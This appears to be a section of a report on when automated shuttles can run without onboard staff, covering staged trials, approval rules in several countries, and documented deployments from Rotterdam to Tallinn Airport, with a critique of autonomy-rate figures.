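| Public service | Passengers, at first for a few hours a day | Three months within every safety limit before each extension of hours | An injury, or twice as many requests for help |

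A silent observer does not help the shuttle with ordinary problems. Whenever they would previously have taken over, they press a button that marks the recording without affecting the driving. Engineers can then compare what the shuttle did with what their simulation predicted, which tests both the simulation and the shuttle. The observer must still stop the shuttle to protect someone, but waiting to see whether it will brake leaves less distance for stopping. The company should therefore test the most dangerous situations on a track with dummies first.

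If the observer prevents a contact, that counts as one event, and the company would need about 95,000 miles instead of 60,000 at 95 per cent confidence. The company will probably also change the software to fix the fault, and some of the earlier miles may then no longer count.

Running the shuttle empty removes the risk to passengers but not to pedestrians, so it should come after the observer stage. This is the first real test of the remote staff, because nobody aboard can solve a problem before they notice it. Employees then ride as passengers to test the parts of the service that depend on having people aboard. Employees know the vehicle and are likely to follow instructions, so the company also needs to include colleagues who use wheelchairs or cannot see well, and to stage a collapse or a fight without warning the remote staff.

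Before a company removes onboard staff, it should agree on what would make it bring them back. Uber put a second operator back in its cars only after one of the cars had killed someone, and a company that has laid off its attendants may find it hard to bring them back after only a near miss. The company should also go back a stage when it adds a route or makes a major software update, and stay there until it has new evidence.

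### Optimus Ride's published approach

Optimus Ride described three phases of safety work in its statement for the Massachusetts authorities. In the first, engineers identified hazards and turned them into design requirements. In the second, they tested the system in simulation, including under "stressed" conditions, then on a closed course and finally on public roads. In the third, they monitored vehicles in service and made sure each one ran the correct version of the software.

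These processes and the staff training are sensible, and a safety case would need most of them. But the company described its methods without giving results. It said it monitored "leading indicators" of safety but didn't name any or give limits for them. The 2019 application described a final assessment by safety engineers before each system went onto public roads, but gave no test score or failure rate that would have made them refuse.

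The company applied to test with staff aboard and promised that a trained operator would always be present, so it would be unfair to fault it for not proving that the shuttles could run without one. But its answers in the application show how much the design depended on the safety driver, who was the fallback when the system could not find a safe path or had certain faults, and who had to move the vehicle to a safe place after a crash. The company would have needed another way to do each of these things before it could run the shuttles without onboard staff.

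Optimus Ride said it decided to open the Navy Yard service after extensive testing in Boston's marine industrial park, when it "felt confident in the safety, reliability, and comfort of its service". That confidence may have been enough with two employees in each vehicle. To remove the safety driver, the company would have needed a criterion that someone else could check, such as 60,000 miles on the Brooklyn loop without a takeover that replays showed had prevented a collision. None of its statements to Boston or Massachusetts included such a number for removing either employee.

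## Who must approve the removal of onboard staff?

On a fenced site closed to the public, a company may be able to take its staff off a shuttle without a permit from any road authority. It still needs the site owner's consent and an insurer willing to cover the service, and it must follow workplace safety law and often vehicle construction rules. If the public can drive or walk in, road law may also apply, in which case the approvals depend on the country or, in the United States, the state.

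### What private land changes

The site owner decides who may run vehicles on its roads and can attach conditions. It could ask to see the safety case, limit operating hours, or require attendants to return after a near miss. Where road law doesn't apply, the owner may be the only outsider who reads the safety case. The manager of an industrial park has probably never assessed one, so it would be sensible to pay an independent engineer to review it.

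An insurer can also block the change by refusing to cover a shuttle without onboard staff. An owner unsure how much cover to demand could start from the minimums for public roads in the Massachusetts Department of Transportation's *Memorandum of Agreement to Test Automated Driving Systems on Public Ways* (2020), the contract the department signs with each testing company. Those minimums include $1 million for vehicle liability and $5 million of extra "umbrella" cover.

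Workplace safety law applies because the shuttle drives among people who are working. Under the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to kill or seriously injure their employees. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also makes employers responsible for risks to people they don't employ, such as passengers and visitors. Neither law specifically requires an attendant on a shuttle, but after an accident an inspector could ask why the company thought it was safe to remove one.

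Federal vehicle standards in the United States cover vehicles made mainly for public roads, so they would apply to a converted road car but not to a machine built only for airport aprons. In October 2018, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the standards, ordered the operator Transdev to stop carrying schoolchildren in an EasyMile shuttle at Babcock Ranch, a planned community in Florida. The shuttle had an attendant and travelled at about 8 mph, but NHTSA had allowed it into the country only for testing and demonstrations and had not approved its use as a school bus.

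Road law can apply on privately owned roads. In Massachusetts, MassDOT counts a road as a "public way" if the general public may use it as "invitees or licensees", people the owner invites or allows in. A shopping centre's roads would probably qualify, but a factory yard open only to staff probably would not. The Brooklyn Navy Yard was subject to New York's rules, but with a public ferry stop and an owner hoping for more visitors, it would have been a borderline case under the Massachusetts definition.

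British law on careless driving and compulsory insurance covers roads and "other public places". It would be hard to argue that this excludes the busy private roads of Milton Park, where the Mi-Link minibus ran. In 2016, California passed a special law to allow tests of shuttles without a steering wheel or an operator aboard at a business park in Contra Costa County, because the route could include public roads inside the park.

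A crash on a private site can also affect a company's permission to test elsewhere. Under the Massachusetts agreement, a major crash outside the state suspends all of the company's testing in Massachusetts. From 2020, a major crash at the Navy Yard could therefore have stopped Optimus Ride's tests in Boston.

### Massachusetts

A company cannot remove the last onboard employee on public ways in Massachusetts, Optimus Ride's home state. MassDOT's agreement makes a software operator optional but requires a trained test driver in the driver's seat "or other location in the vehicle" from which they can watch the road and take immediate control. An attendant holding a controller might meet this requirement, but a remote driver cannot. The agreement defines "remote driver" but has no provision for one to replace the test driver.

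MassDOT approves the company, and the owner of any public road on the route must also approve the testing plan. MassDOT's *Learn about automated driving systems in Massachusetts* lists the documents that applicants must file, including evidence of earlier testing, a safety plan and proof of insurance. The company then submits quarterly reports, which MassDOT publishes. These reports must describe system failures, takeover procedures and the amount of testing, but they need not give the number of takeovers, which helps explain why Optimus Ride's later reports left it out.

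Waymo wants to operate in Massachusetts, but legislators would first have to change the law, according to *Autonomous vehicles gaining momentum in Massachusetts* (Boston 25 News, June 2026). The governor's office had already dropped a proposal to change it that spring. Wilkins (2026), citing the Boston Globe, reports in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* that the office did so after the state's economic development secretary met with labour leaders, including leaders of a union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers. The union was concerned about its members' jobs, and even an excellent safety case would not have addressed that concern.

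### California and the federal vehicle rules

California has accepted applications for driverless testing on public roads since April 2018. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the vehicles, and a company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Under the 2018 rules, applicants needed a two-way link that let a remote operator monitor the vehicle and talk to anyone aboard. They also had to certify that the vehicle could reach a minimal risk condition by itself, give the police and fire services a plan for dealing with the vehicle, and notify local authorities, who had no veto. The DMV proposed a broad revision in 2025, so later applicants may face further conditions.

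California has since added duties for companies that already hold permits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), the law regulates where remote drivers may work and what licences they need, requires "local incident technicians" to attend incidents in person, and sets penalties for blocking emergency operations. A shuttle company that moved its staff to a distant centre to save money would still have to pay for technicians near the route.

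The states mostly decide who may operate a vehicle and where, while NHTSA regulates how manufacturers build it. The Navy Yard's GEM cars were low-speed vehicles, a federal class with a top speed of 20 to 25 mph and a maximum loaded weight below 3,000 lb. These vehicles need lights, mirrors, a windscreen and seat belts, but not airbags. The federal rules for this class set no standard for driving software and don't require a person at the wheel. So Optimus Ride could probably have removed its staff from these cars without new federal approval, as long as it kept the required equipment.

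Pods without manual controls are harder to get onto American roads because many do not meet the standards for ordinary vehicles. NHTSA let EasyMile import its shuttles temporarily for research and demonstrations, and it can withdraw such permission. After the passenger's fall in Columbus in February 2020, it barred EasyMile's shuttles in ten states from carrying passengers. Manufacturers can also apply for an exemption from particular standards. NHTSA granted one to Nuro, also in February 2020, for a low-speed delivery vehicle with no mirrors or windscreen. Because that vehicle carried only goods, Nuro did not have to show how it would protect passengers.

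On 3 September 2026, the Department of Transportation published a national strategy that includes plans to modernise these standards and decide on further exemptions. The strategy creates no binding obligations, according to Legal 500. That July, NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews and warned that it could take enforcement action.

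### Britain

British trials can already run with no company staff aboard. The law requires a safety operator who is ready to take control, but that person may be inside the vehicle or elsewhere, according to *What's it like to operate an autonomous passenger vehicle?* by Darwin CAV, the company behind a Navya shuttle at Harwell. The 2026 edition of PAS 1881, however, covers only trials with an operator aboard.

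The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a route to services that need no such operator. A vehicle must pass a "self-driving test", which requires that it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the government must set safety principles with the aim that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This benchmark is stricter than the average safety record of human drivers, which includes crashes by drunk and distracted people.

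The government published ten draft principles in June 2026. National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that any comparison with human drivers should use data from similar places and circumstances. A shuttle company could not, for example, compare its record on a 15 mph campus road with that of drivers on a motorway. The consultation closed on 9 September. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), published two weeks later, reports that a further consultation, on the rest of the framework, is still expected, and puts wider deployment in 2027 or later.

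Passenger services can start sooner under a separate permit. The government published the regulations in April 2026, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026), and opened applications on 22 May. The department's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026) explains that the government checks safety and cyber security, and that the local transport authority must also consent.

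In London, this gives Transport for London a veto over services but not over the trials that come before them. The London Assembly Transport Committee reported in October that Transport for London had not published its criteria for consent or set a date for publishing them. A company could therefore finish its trials before learning what it would have to prove about accessibility or emergency access.

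### Germany

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow vehicles with no driver on public roads within approved areas. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and an authority in the relevant state approves the area. The manufacturer must file a risk assessment and a safety concept, among other documents.

The law also requires a *technical supervisor*, a qualified person who can remotely switch off the vehicle's automated driving and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, so the vehicle must avoid collisions without help, and it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if it loses the connection.

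In Germany, the technical supervisor's role amounts to remote assistance. Remote driving comes under a separate ordinance, in force since December 2025, so a company cannot simply use its technical supervisor as a substitute driver.

### Singapore

Singapore has regulated autonomous vehicles through a temporary trial regime, or "sandbox", since 2017. The regime was due to expire in 2022, but Parliament extended it to August 2027 (Lianhe Zaobao, *无人车监管沙盒期限 延长至2027年8月*, 2021). A bill introduced on 8 September 2026 would extend it again, to 31 December 2028, so that current services can continue until a fuller law is ready, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Media Factsheet* (2026). The bill would also create a second sandbox, lasting until 30 September 2031, for vehicles on public paths, such as robotic sweepers.

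Singapore's Parliament passed the *Land Transport and Related Matters (No. 2) Bill* (2026) on 7 October, according to CNA's *Parliament passes law banning online sales and ads for non-compliant active mobility devices*. The bill lets the minister choose when it takes effect. The government aims to introduce the fuller law in 2027, and Berita Harian's *Pemerintah sasar perkenal rang kenderaan berautonomi pada 2027* (2026) reports that members of parliament asked for clearer rules on liability and insurance.

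The extension does not determine when the safety operators in Punggol can leave. Transport minister Jeffrey Siow told Parliament that vehicles must prove safe and reliable in their intended conditions before they carry passengers with an operator aboard. The Business Times' *No cap on autonomous vehicles given growing transport needs* describes no separate test for removing that operator. Sarah Ahmad has qualified as a remote operator at Grab, but her qualification does not show that the vehicles are ready to run without an operator aboard.

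### The approval systems compared

| System | Who approves | Must someone be aboard? | What remote staff must be able to do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, testing | MassDOT and the owner of the public road | Yes, a driver able to take immediate control | Nothing specified; they cannot replace the driver | Testing history, safety plan, insurance, quarterly reports |
| California, driverless testing (2018 rules) | DMV; Public Utilities Commission for passengers | No | Monitor the vehicle and talk to people aboard | Certificates of capability, emergency plan, staff training, insurance |
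| US federal vehicle rules | NHTSA, for imports and exemptions | No general rule | No general rule | Compliance with standards, or a case for an exemption |
| Britain, trials | National government | No, if an operator elsewhere is ready | Take control when necessary | Safety case under a non-statutory code |
| Britain, passenger permits | National government, with local consent | No | Depends on the service | Safety and cyber-security assessments |
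| Germany | Federal authority for the vehicle, state authority for the area | No | Switch off automated driving and approve manoeuvres | Risk assessment and safety concept |
| Singapore, trial regime | Land Transport Authority | Operators still ride in Punggol | No public standard for replacing them | Proof of safe operation in the intended conditions; incident reports |

### What an approval shows

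An approval, such as the one Estonia issued for Tallinn Airport in August 2026, means that an authority accepted a company's evidence for a particular service. It does not measure how often the vehicle makes a dangerous mistake, and a company with a driverless permit can still keep an employee in every vehicle.

Outsiders often cannot check the evidence behind an approval. In January 2022, Waymo sued the California DMV to keep parts of its permit application secret, including how its cars handled certain emergencies and how the company analysed crashes. A judge blocked the release the following month. Waymo's commercial argument was reasonable, since competitors could have learned from its engineering, but the ruling meant that passengers could not read material that had helped persuade the DMV.

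Regulators can also receive accident data without publishing it. In Singapore, operators must report incidents that involve other people or damage property, and The Business Times reported in October 2026 that the government was still looking into regularly publishing more data. Britain widened its permit regulations so that the authorities could share more information with emergency services. This should help fire crews at the roadside, but it does not give passengers more information.

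An authority could publish more without revealing software designs, including the approved route and weather limits, the number of remote staff on duty, the highest crash rate it would accept, and the events that would suspend the service. On a private site outside road law, there may be no approval file. A worker who crosses the shuttle's path every day would then have to ask the owner or the company what evidence they relied on when they decided to remove the staff.

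## Where have shuttles run without onboard staff, and what is known of the results?

An early shuttle service without onboard staff opened in Rotterdam in 1999. Most of the other known examples are recent and have short routes. The companies involved supply most of the figures, and they rarely separate the distance driven with nobody aboard from the distance driven with an employee ready to stop the shuttle. News reports use "driverless" for plans, tests with empty vehicles and passenger services, but only passenger services can show whether passengers manage without staff.

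### Rotterdam's ParkShuttle

The ParkShuttle links the Kralingse Zoom metro station in Rotterdam with the Rivium business park in neighbouring Capelle aan den IJssel. With six shuttles on a 1.1-mile (1.8 km) route, it is about the same size as the Brooklyn Navy Yard service was, but it has its own track and runs at 20 mph (32 km/h). In 2018 it carried about 1,200 riders a day, roughly twice the number Optimus Ride forecast for Brooklyn.

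The track removes many of the hazards that onboard staff handled elsewhere. The shuttles don't have to steer around parked cars or turn across oncoming traffic, and nobody can overtake them at a pedestrian crossing. They meet cars, cyclists and pedestrians only at level crossings, so the designers know where to expect them. Small magnets in the road surface let each shuttle check its position without the satellite corrections that sometimes failed at Yellowstone.

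The operators removed the onboard steward in steps. In 1997, a shuttle drove for three months without passengers. For the next three months, test passengers rode in it while staff simulated crossing traffic. A steward stayed aboard throughout this experimental phase. Once regular passengers were using the service, the operators decided they no longer needed a steward.

A second generation of shuttles, each with room for 22 passengers, opened in December 2006. Soon afterwards, two of them collided while running without drivers. The system had lost communication while starting up, and staff had removed a vehicle from the track. A supervisor then mistakenly let the two shuttles enter a single-lane section from opposite ends. Their obstacle detection reacted but could not prevent the collision.

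The shuttles' speed at the time is unclear, but at 32 km/h, a shuttle that takes half a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 18 m to stop. Two shuttles approaching each other at that speed need about 35 m between them, so a system designed to stop for stationary obstacles could detect the other shuttle and still brake too late. The separate track kept cars away from the shuttles but made their safety depend on whoever controlled the single-lane sections.

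The track also has a practical disadvantage. Construction of a car park blocked it from April to December 2011, and because the shuttles could not take another road, the operator ran replacement buses.

Accounts of the service mention no significant problems since the repairs after the collision, but they give no figures for passenger falls, emergency stops or contacts at the crossings. The shuttles have apparently run successfully for a long period, but there is no crash rate to compare with other shuttles. The operator's current contract, which runs to 2033, includes plans to extend the route to a waterbus stop, partly on a public road in mixed traffic. The shuttles would meet parked cars and turning vehicles on that road, so their record on the separate track would be weak evidence of how safely they would run there.

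### Optimus Ride's driverless vehicle

Just before the Brooklyn Navy Yard launch in August 2019, Streetsblog NYC's *Autonomous Vehicle CEO* reported that Optimus Ride's vehicles already had "total autonomy" in Boston's Seaport district and the nearby Raymond Flynn industrial park. If this meant that no staff were aboard, the company had removed staff from its vehicles on public roads in Boston before it opened in Brooklyn with two employees in every vehicle.

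Streetsblog's claim, which it did not attribute to anyone, was almost certainly wrong. In March 2018, 17 months before the article appeared, Optimus Ride had told the City of Boston that it kept at least two employees in the vehicle at all times during testing, and the city required a safety driver in the driver's seat. Optimus Ride's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing City of Boston Progress Report* for the last quarter of 2019 still described takeovers by safety drivers around the same industrial park. The Streetsblog reporter may have assumed that a vehicle driving itself had nobody supervising it.

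Optimus Ride had a vehicle designed to run without a safety driver, but it reported tests only on a closed course. It began the project at the start of 2019 and had a vehicle without a steering wheel running by the end of the year. A remote monitor followed the vehicle's status. The company called the testing "significant" but gave no mileage, speed or number of faults. It also did not say whether anyone rode inside or whether the remote monitor could stop the vehicle.

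Optimus Ride's example of a common takeover that quarter was driving round police officers who were directing traffic by hand at construction work. A driverless vehicle would have to understand an officer's gestures or ask a remote worker to interpret them. A closed course tests this only if engineers stage it, and the company did not say whether they had. It described software that checked whether the vehicle's components were working, and tests of those components under shock, vibration and extreme temperatures. Neither shows whether the vehicle can interpret an officer's gestures correctly.

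None of Optimus Ride's published reports describes a public service without onboard staff. By 2021 the company was mostly driving manually in Boston to collect data. It closed in January 2022 and sold its technology to Magna, a Canadian car-parts supplier. Magna announced that it had added more than 120 engineers, including most of Optimus Ride's engineering team, to strengthen its work on systems that assist human drivers.

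Optimus Ride never published the results of its driverless vehicle's tests, so the closure does not show that the vehicle failed them. But the promised move to remote operation at the Navy Yard never went beyond a plan, and the service's passenger numbers cannot be counted as experience of running without onboard staff.

### Announcements by EasyMile and Robotic Research

In June 2019, EasyMile announced that a shuttle service had already run for eight months with only a remote supervisor, so it must have started around October 2018. Intelligent Transport reported that the company planned to introduce fully driverless services on "other campuses" during 2019 and in mixed traffic during 2020. The word "other" suggests that the first site was also a campus, but EasyMile did not name it, so outsiders cannot ask the site's owner how often a technician had to rescue the shuttle or whether anyone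 was hurt.

It is unclear whether the services planned for 2019 and 2020 opened on time. EasyMile's shuttle at the Wright Brothers memorial still carried an attendant in 2021, but this was only one site, and rules differ between countries. Navya's shuttles in Las Vegas, in Ann Arbor and at Texas A&M University also had attendants, so these services provide no direct evidence of how its shuttles would perform without one. Navya may have run unattended services elsewhere.

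Robotic Research, which made the driving system for the Olli shuttle, announced plans to test shuttles without an onboard attendant. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Robotic Research Plans to Test Low-Speed Autonomous Shuttles Without a Safety Driver* reported that the tests were due to start in the second quarter but did not give the year. Attendants would first work from fixed positions at the test site and later move to a monitoring facility elsewhere. This order is sensible because someone on site can walk over to a stuck shuttle while the company learns how often shuttles get stuck.

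The company had a commercial reason to run the tests. It called remote oversight "integral to the viability of low-speed shuttles", and many transit operators wanted regulators to allow it. Its president, Alberto Lacaze, acknowledged that the necessary redundancy and safety certification would be "a significant undertaking". He argued that engineers had to design for full automation from the start, and could not achieve it by adding more driver-assistance features.

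It is unclear whether the tests took place. The Olli shuttles that crashed in Dunedin and Whitby in 2021, and those at Yellowstone the same year, all had attendants aboard. The announcement therefore shows only what Robotic Research intended to do, not that any shuttle ran without onboard staff.

### Resorts World Sentosa, Singapore

The Chinese company WeRide began running its Robobus, a small automated bus, at Resorts World Sentosa in June 2024, with staff aboard. On 17 July 2025, WeRide (2025) announced that Singapore's Land Transport Authority had approved public rides without a safety officer. The approval was the first of its kind in South-East Asia, according to Mothership's *Driverless bus without any safety officer approved by LTA* (2025). The Singapore Land Authority, a government body, confirms the date in *Geospatial Power! WeRide* (2025).

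South China Morning Post's *China's WeRide launches Southeast Asia's first fully driverless bus service in Singapore* (2025) describes a bus that serves a fixed 1.2 km loop every 12 minutes, connecting three hotels with a shopping mall. Staff from the Singapore Land Authority took a 12-minute ride in October 2024. If they rode the whole loop, the bus averaged 6 km/h including stops, about a brisk walking pace. Its top speed on the route and the amount of other traffic on the road are unclear.

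The Singapore Land Authority called that ride "driverless", although it took place nine months before the approval to remove the safety officer. The word evidently meant that the bus was steering itself. A count of Sentosa rides without a safety officer would therefore start in July 2025.

WeRide said the approval followed tests and safety assessments of its remote operations and the bus's performance on the road. *Fully driverless WeRide Robobus service begins in Singapore* (James, 2025) gives the same account. It is less clear how many people watch the bus, and whether they can drive it or only send it guidance.

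The distance driven and any incidents since then are also unclear, but the distance can be roughly estimated from the timetable. One bus making a loop every 12 minutes for ten hours a day would drive 60 km a day, or about 22,000 km a year. Even with no collisions over that distance, the true collision rate could be as high as one every 7,300 km.

WeRide's vehicles also serve Punggol, where Grab operates them on public routes of 10 to 12 km. The companies completed more than 25,000 km of automated testing before the public service opened in April 2026, but safety operators were still aboard that November. WeRide had removed staff from a short resort loop under the same regulator more than a year earlier. So a company cannot expect approval at one site to carry over to another, even within one small country.

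### An empty test at Zurich Airport

In early September 2026, two WeRide shuttle buses at Zurich Airport made their first trips without a safety driver. Moneycab's *Flughafen Zürich* reported that the airport had been preparing for this since March 2025. The buses carry airport employees on a set route that does not cross any aircraft taxiways, where a breakdown would be especially serious.

Employees of two partner companies, the ground handler Swissport and the transport company Krummen Kerzers, watch the buses from a "remote cockpit" and can intervene. The airport retrained the former safety drivers for this work. These drivers already know where the buses have trouble, which later recruits may not.

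The buses were to run without passengers for about the first four weeks, and employees were then to start using them again, according to cash.ch's *Flughafen Zürich lässt Shuttlebusse ohne Sicherheitsperson fahren*. The September trips, which carried no passengers, could therefore show whether the buses and remote staff handled traffic and faults, but not whether an employee who fell ill aboard would get help.

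The two buses had driven more than 15,000 km in the 18 months of the pilot, nearly all of it with a safety driver aboard. That is about 190 km a week for both buses together. At that pace, four weeks of empty running would add less than 800 km, enough to find common problems but probably not rare ones. Moneycab gives no figures for incidents or remote interventions.

The airport wants each remote worker to eventually watch several buses. Its innovation manager, Raphael Glaesener, told the news agency AWP that automated driving still needs people but changes their tasks. The airport also hopes that automation will ease an expected shortage of skilled workers, which it can do only if each bus needs fewer people. The pilot was due to run until the end of 2026, and the partners were still considering whether to extend it.

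### Tallinn Airport, from 2023 to 2026

Tallinn Airport has the best-documented recent example of a shuttle carrying people without onboard staff. The MiCa, an eight-seat electric pod made by the Estonian company Auve Tech, carries maintenance workers there. It can reach 25 km/h (about 16 mph) and run for up to 20 hours a day, according to *Smart, electric and autonomous* (Gomez, 2026). The speed limit on the airport route is not clear.

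On 24 January 2023, Magnetic MRO, an aircraft maintenance company, started using autonomous shuttles at Tallinn Airport to move employees and small packages between its hangars (Tallinn Airport, *Magnetic MRO started transporting workers and small packages*, 2023). An operator rode aboard at first, and the plan was to remove the operator after a longer period of testing (Airport Industry-News, *Magnetic MRO deploys autonomous shuttles at Tallinn Airport*).

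The tests covered 2,150 km and carried 215 passengers, according to Investor.bg's *Намира ли се на кръстопът ЕС по отношение на автономните превозни средства?*, a Bulgarian article based on Euronews reporting. It gives the month as January but no year, so the figures may come from the first weeks in 2023 or from a later trial. That is 10 km of driving per passenger, much further than a trip between hangars is likely to be. The shuttles must have driven much of the distance empty or carrying only goods, so the tests gave little experience of looking after passengers.

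According to AviationPros, the project moved from testing to commercial service in 2025, and regulators authorised it to remove the onboard operators in August 2026. On 7 October the companies demonstrated the shuttles running without them. The shuttles follow set routes near aircraft, ground equipment and other airport traffic. Together they cover about 1,000 km a week, and each has its own remote supervisor.

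Even at top speed, the shuttles would need at least 40 hours to drive that weekly distance. With one supervisor per vehicle, someone has to be at a desk for all of those hours and while the shuttles wait. Auve Tech has therefore moved staff out of the vehicles without reducing the number it needs to watch them. The company is developing a system that would let one supervisor watch several shuttles.

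At 1,000 km a week, the shuttles drove less than 10,000 km between the authorisation and the October demonstration. AviationPros mentions no collisions, but gives no count of incidents, emergency stops or remote interventions. Even if the shuttles had no collisions in that time, their true collision rate could still be as high as about one every three weeks. The earlier years of driving may support the case for removing staff, but an operator was there to correct mistakes for at least part of that time.

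Auve Tech described the service as Europe's first authorised autonomous passenger transport at an airport without an onboard safety operator. This is consistent with Zurich's account, because Zurich's first trips came a few weeks later and had nobody on board. The claim covers only airports, so it excludes services elsewhere, such as the ParkShuttle, and it is not evidence of how safely the shuttles drive.

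### Who authorised the Tallinn service, and on what evidence?

AviationPros does not name the authority that approved the change. It was probably Estonia's Transport Administration, which issues permits for testing automated vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Estonia* (2024). Under the procedure described there, a manufacturer first submits documents about the vehicle. Officials then inspect it and check that it meets the rules for its category, and a test in a closed area follows.

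In July 2024 Estonia still had no dedicated legal framework for testing self-driving vehicles. The Transport Administration said companies could test on public roads if a person was ready to control the vehicle remotely, according to ERR News' *Self-driving vehicle testing goes on, though legislation not yet formulated*. This condition may explain why every shuttle at the airport has its own supervisor. If the regulator requires one supervisor per shuttle, better software alone will not let Auve Tech reduce the staff.

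ERR News' *Estonia's first remotely operated taxi crash raises accountability questions*, published in July 2026, says that fully driverless vehicles were "still not permitted in Estonia", but the airport's authorisation came only weeks later. The report may have referred only to public roads, where the rules could differ from those inside an airport fence, or the regulator may have made an exception. No public account from the regulator has come to light to settle this, so the weather limits, the permitted speed, the evidence it assessed and the events that would bring the operators back are also unknown.

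The taxi crash shows why the supervisors' powers matter. On 23 July, someone about 15 km away was remotely driving a Bliq taxi through Tallinn. The taxi stopped on a pedestrian crossing when the traffic light turned red. According to the police, the remote driver then decided to continue and accelerated. Drivers in other lanes gave way, but they blocked the view of a vehicle in the bus lane, which collided with the taxi. Nobody was injured.

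Bliq said its technology had worked correctly and blamed human error. At the airport, the automated driving system controls the shuttle, so a supervisor has fewer chances to make the same mistake. But a supervisor who can order a stopped shuttle to continue could also send it into the path of a vehicle hidden from its cameras. It is not clear whether the Tallinn supervisors can give such an order, or whether the system would block it.

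The MiCa had already received approval in Japan. It began running on public streets in Taki, a town in Mie Prefecture, on 29 November 2024, according to Estonia.ee's *Estonian Auve Tech achieves autonomous milestone in Japan*. Telematics Wire's *Auve Tech autonomous vehicle to drive in Japan* carried a release in which the company said the shuttle could run there without a safety operator.

In the same release, Auve Tech's founder, Väino Kaldoja, defined Level 4 as "operation without a safety operator". But a Level 4 vehicle may still have staff aboard, so the approval alone does not show how many trips in Taki ran without company staff in the vehicle. About 20 of Auve Tech's vehicles were running in open traffic in Japan at the time, but this total does not show how many had staff aboard.

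### Why a 99.9 per cent "autonomy rate" does not measure safety

Auve Tech reports an average autonomy rate of 99.9 per cent for the Tallinn shuttles. This is probably the share of distance or time for which the automated driving system was in control, although AviationPros does not define it. The rate is a useful measure of how much driving people still have to do, but it does not measure how often the shuttles endanger someone.

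If the 99.9 per cent rate refers to distance, people drive the shuttles for about 1 km of the 1,000 km they cover each week. The rate would be the same whether that kilometre was one slow trip back to the garage after a flat battery or 100 takeovers of 10 m each, some of which prevented a shuttle from hitting a worker.

A collision does not necessarily lower the autonomy rate. If a shuttle hits a technician while driving itself and nobody takes over, the whole trip still counts as automated. The driving that led to the passengers' falls in Detroit and Columbus would also have counted as a success by this measure.

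The rate can also leave out stops. If it is measured by distance, it is unaffected when a shuttle waits an hour on the apron because its system misidentified steam as a wall. Remote assistance may not affect the rate either, since the system is still driving when a supervisor gives it permission to continue. A shuttle could therefore need remote assistance on every trip and still have a rate of 100 per cent.

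Removing the onboard operator can also raise the rate without any improvement in the software. An operator who thinks the shuttle is too close to a parked cart may take over and drive past it. Without an operator aboard, the shuttle may wait for permission and then pass the cart by itself, which counts as automated driving. It is unclear whether Auve Tech's figure covers the months with operators aboard, the weeks without them, or both.

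Optimus Ride favoured a similar measure, the share of each trip spent in automated mode by time and distance. In its report for late 2019, the company said it had begun recording this and considered it more meaningful than disengagements, but it gave no percentages. The evaluators at the Wright Brothers memorial published their percentages, along with the numbers of emergency stops and detours.

The most useful additional figures for Tallinn would be the number of contacts with people, vehicles and equipment, the number of hard stops, and the number of times a supervisor intervened to prevent a collision. Each figure needs the distance driven and the period covered, with driving before and after August 2026 reported separately. Magnetic MRO's staff use the shuttles every working day, so the companies could collect these figures without running a special trial.

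### The cases compared

| Case | Type of evidence | Start without onboard staff | Route and traffic | Speed | Remote staff | Distance | Known incidents | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParkShuttle, Rotterdam | Passenger service | After trials that began in 1997; public opening in 1999 | 1.8 km, own track with level crossings | 32 km/h | A supervisor; number unclear | Unclear | Two shuttles collided soon after the December 2006 opening | Secondary accounts |
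| EasyMile, unnamed site | Company claim of a service | About October 2018 | Probably a campus | Not given | One supervisor | Not given | Not given | EasyMile |
| Optimus Ride | Closed-course test | Late 2019 | Test course | Not given | A remote monitor | Not given | None reported | Optimus Ride |
| Olli | Announced test | Unclear whether it took place | Not given | Low speed | Attendants on site, later elsewhere | None known | None known | Robotic Research |
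| Taki, Japan | Approval and start of service | Approved by 29 November 2024; actual staffing unclear | Public streets | Vehicle can reach 25 km/h | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Auve Tech |
| Resorts World Sentosa | Passenger service | July 2025 | 1.2 km resort loop; other traffic unclear | About 6 km/h on average, if a loop takes 12 minutes | Yes; number unclear | Unclear | Unclear | WeRide, Singapore authorities and press |
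| Tallinn Airport | Employee service | Authorised in August 2026 | Set routes near aircraft and other airport traffic | Vehicle can reach 25 km/h | One supervisor per vehicle | About 1,000 km a week | No figures given | Auve Tech |
| Zurich Airport | Empty test, with employee rides planned | Early September 2026 | Set staff route with no taxiway crossings | Not given | Remote cockpit; number per bus not given | Over 15,000 km in the whole pilot, nearly all with a safety driver | No figures given | Zurich Airport |
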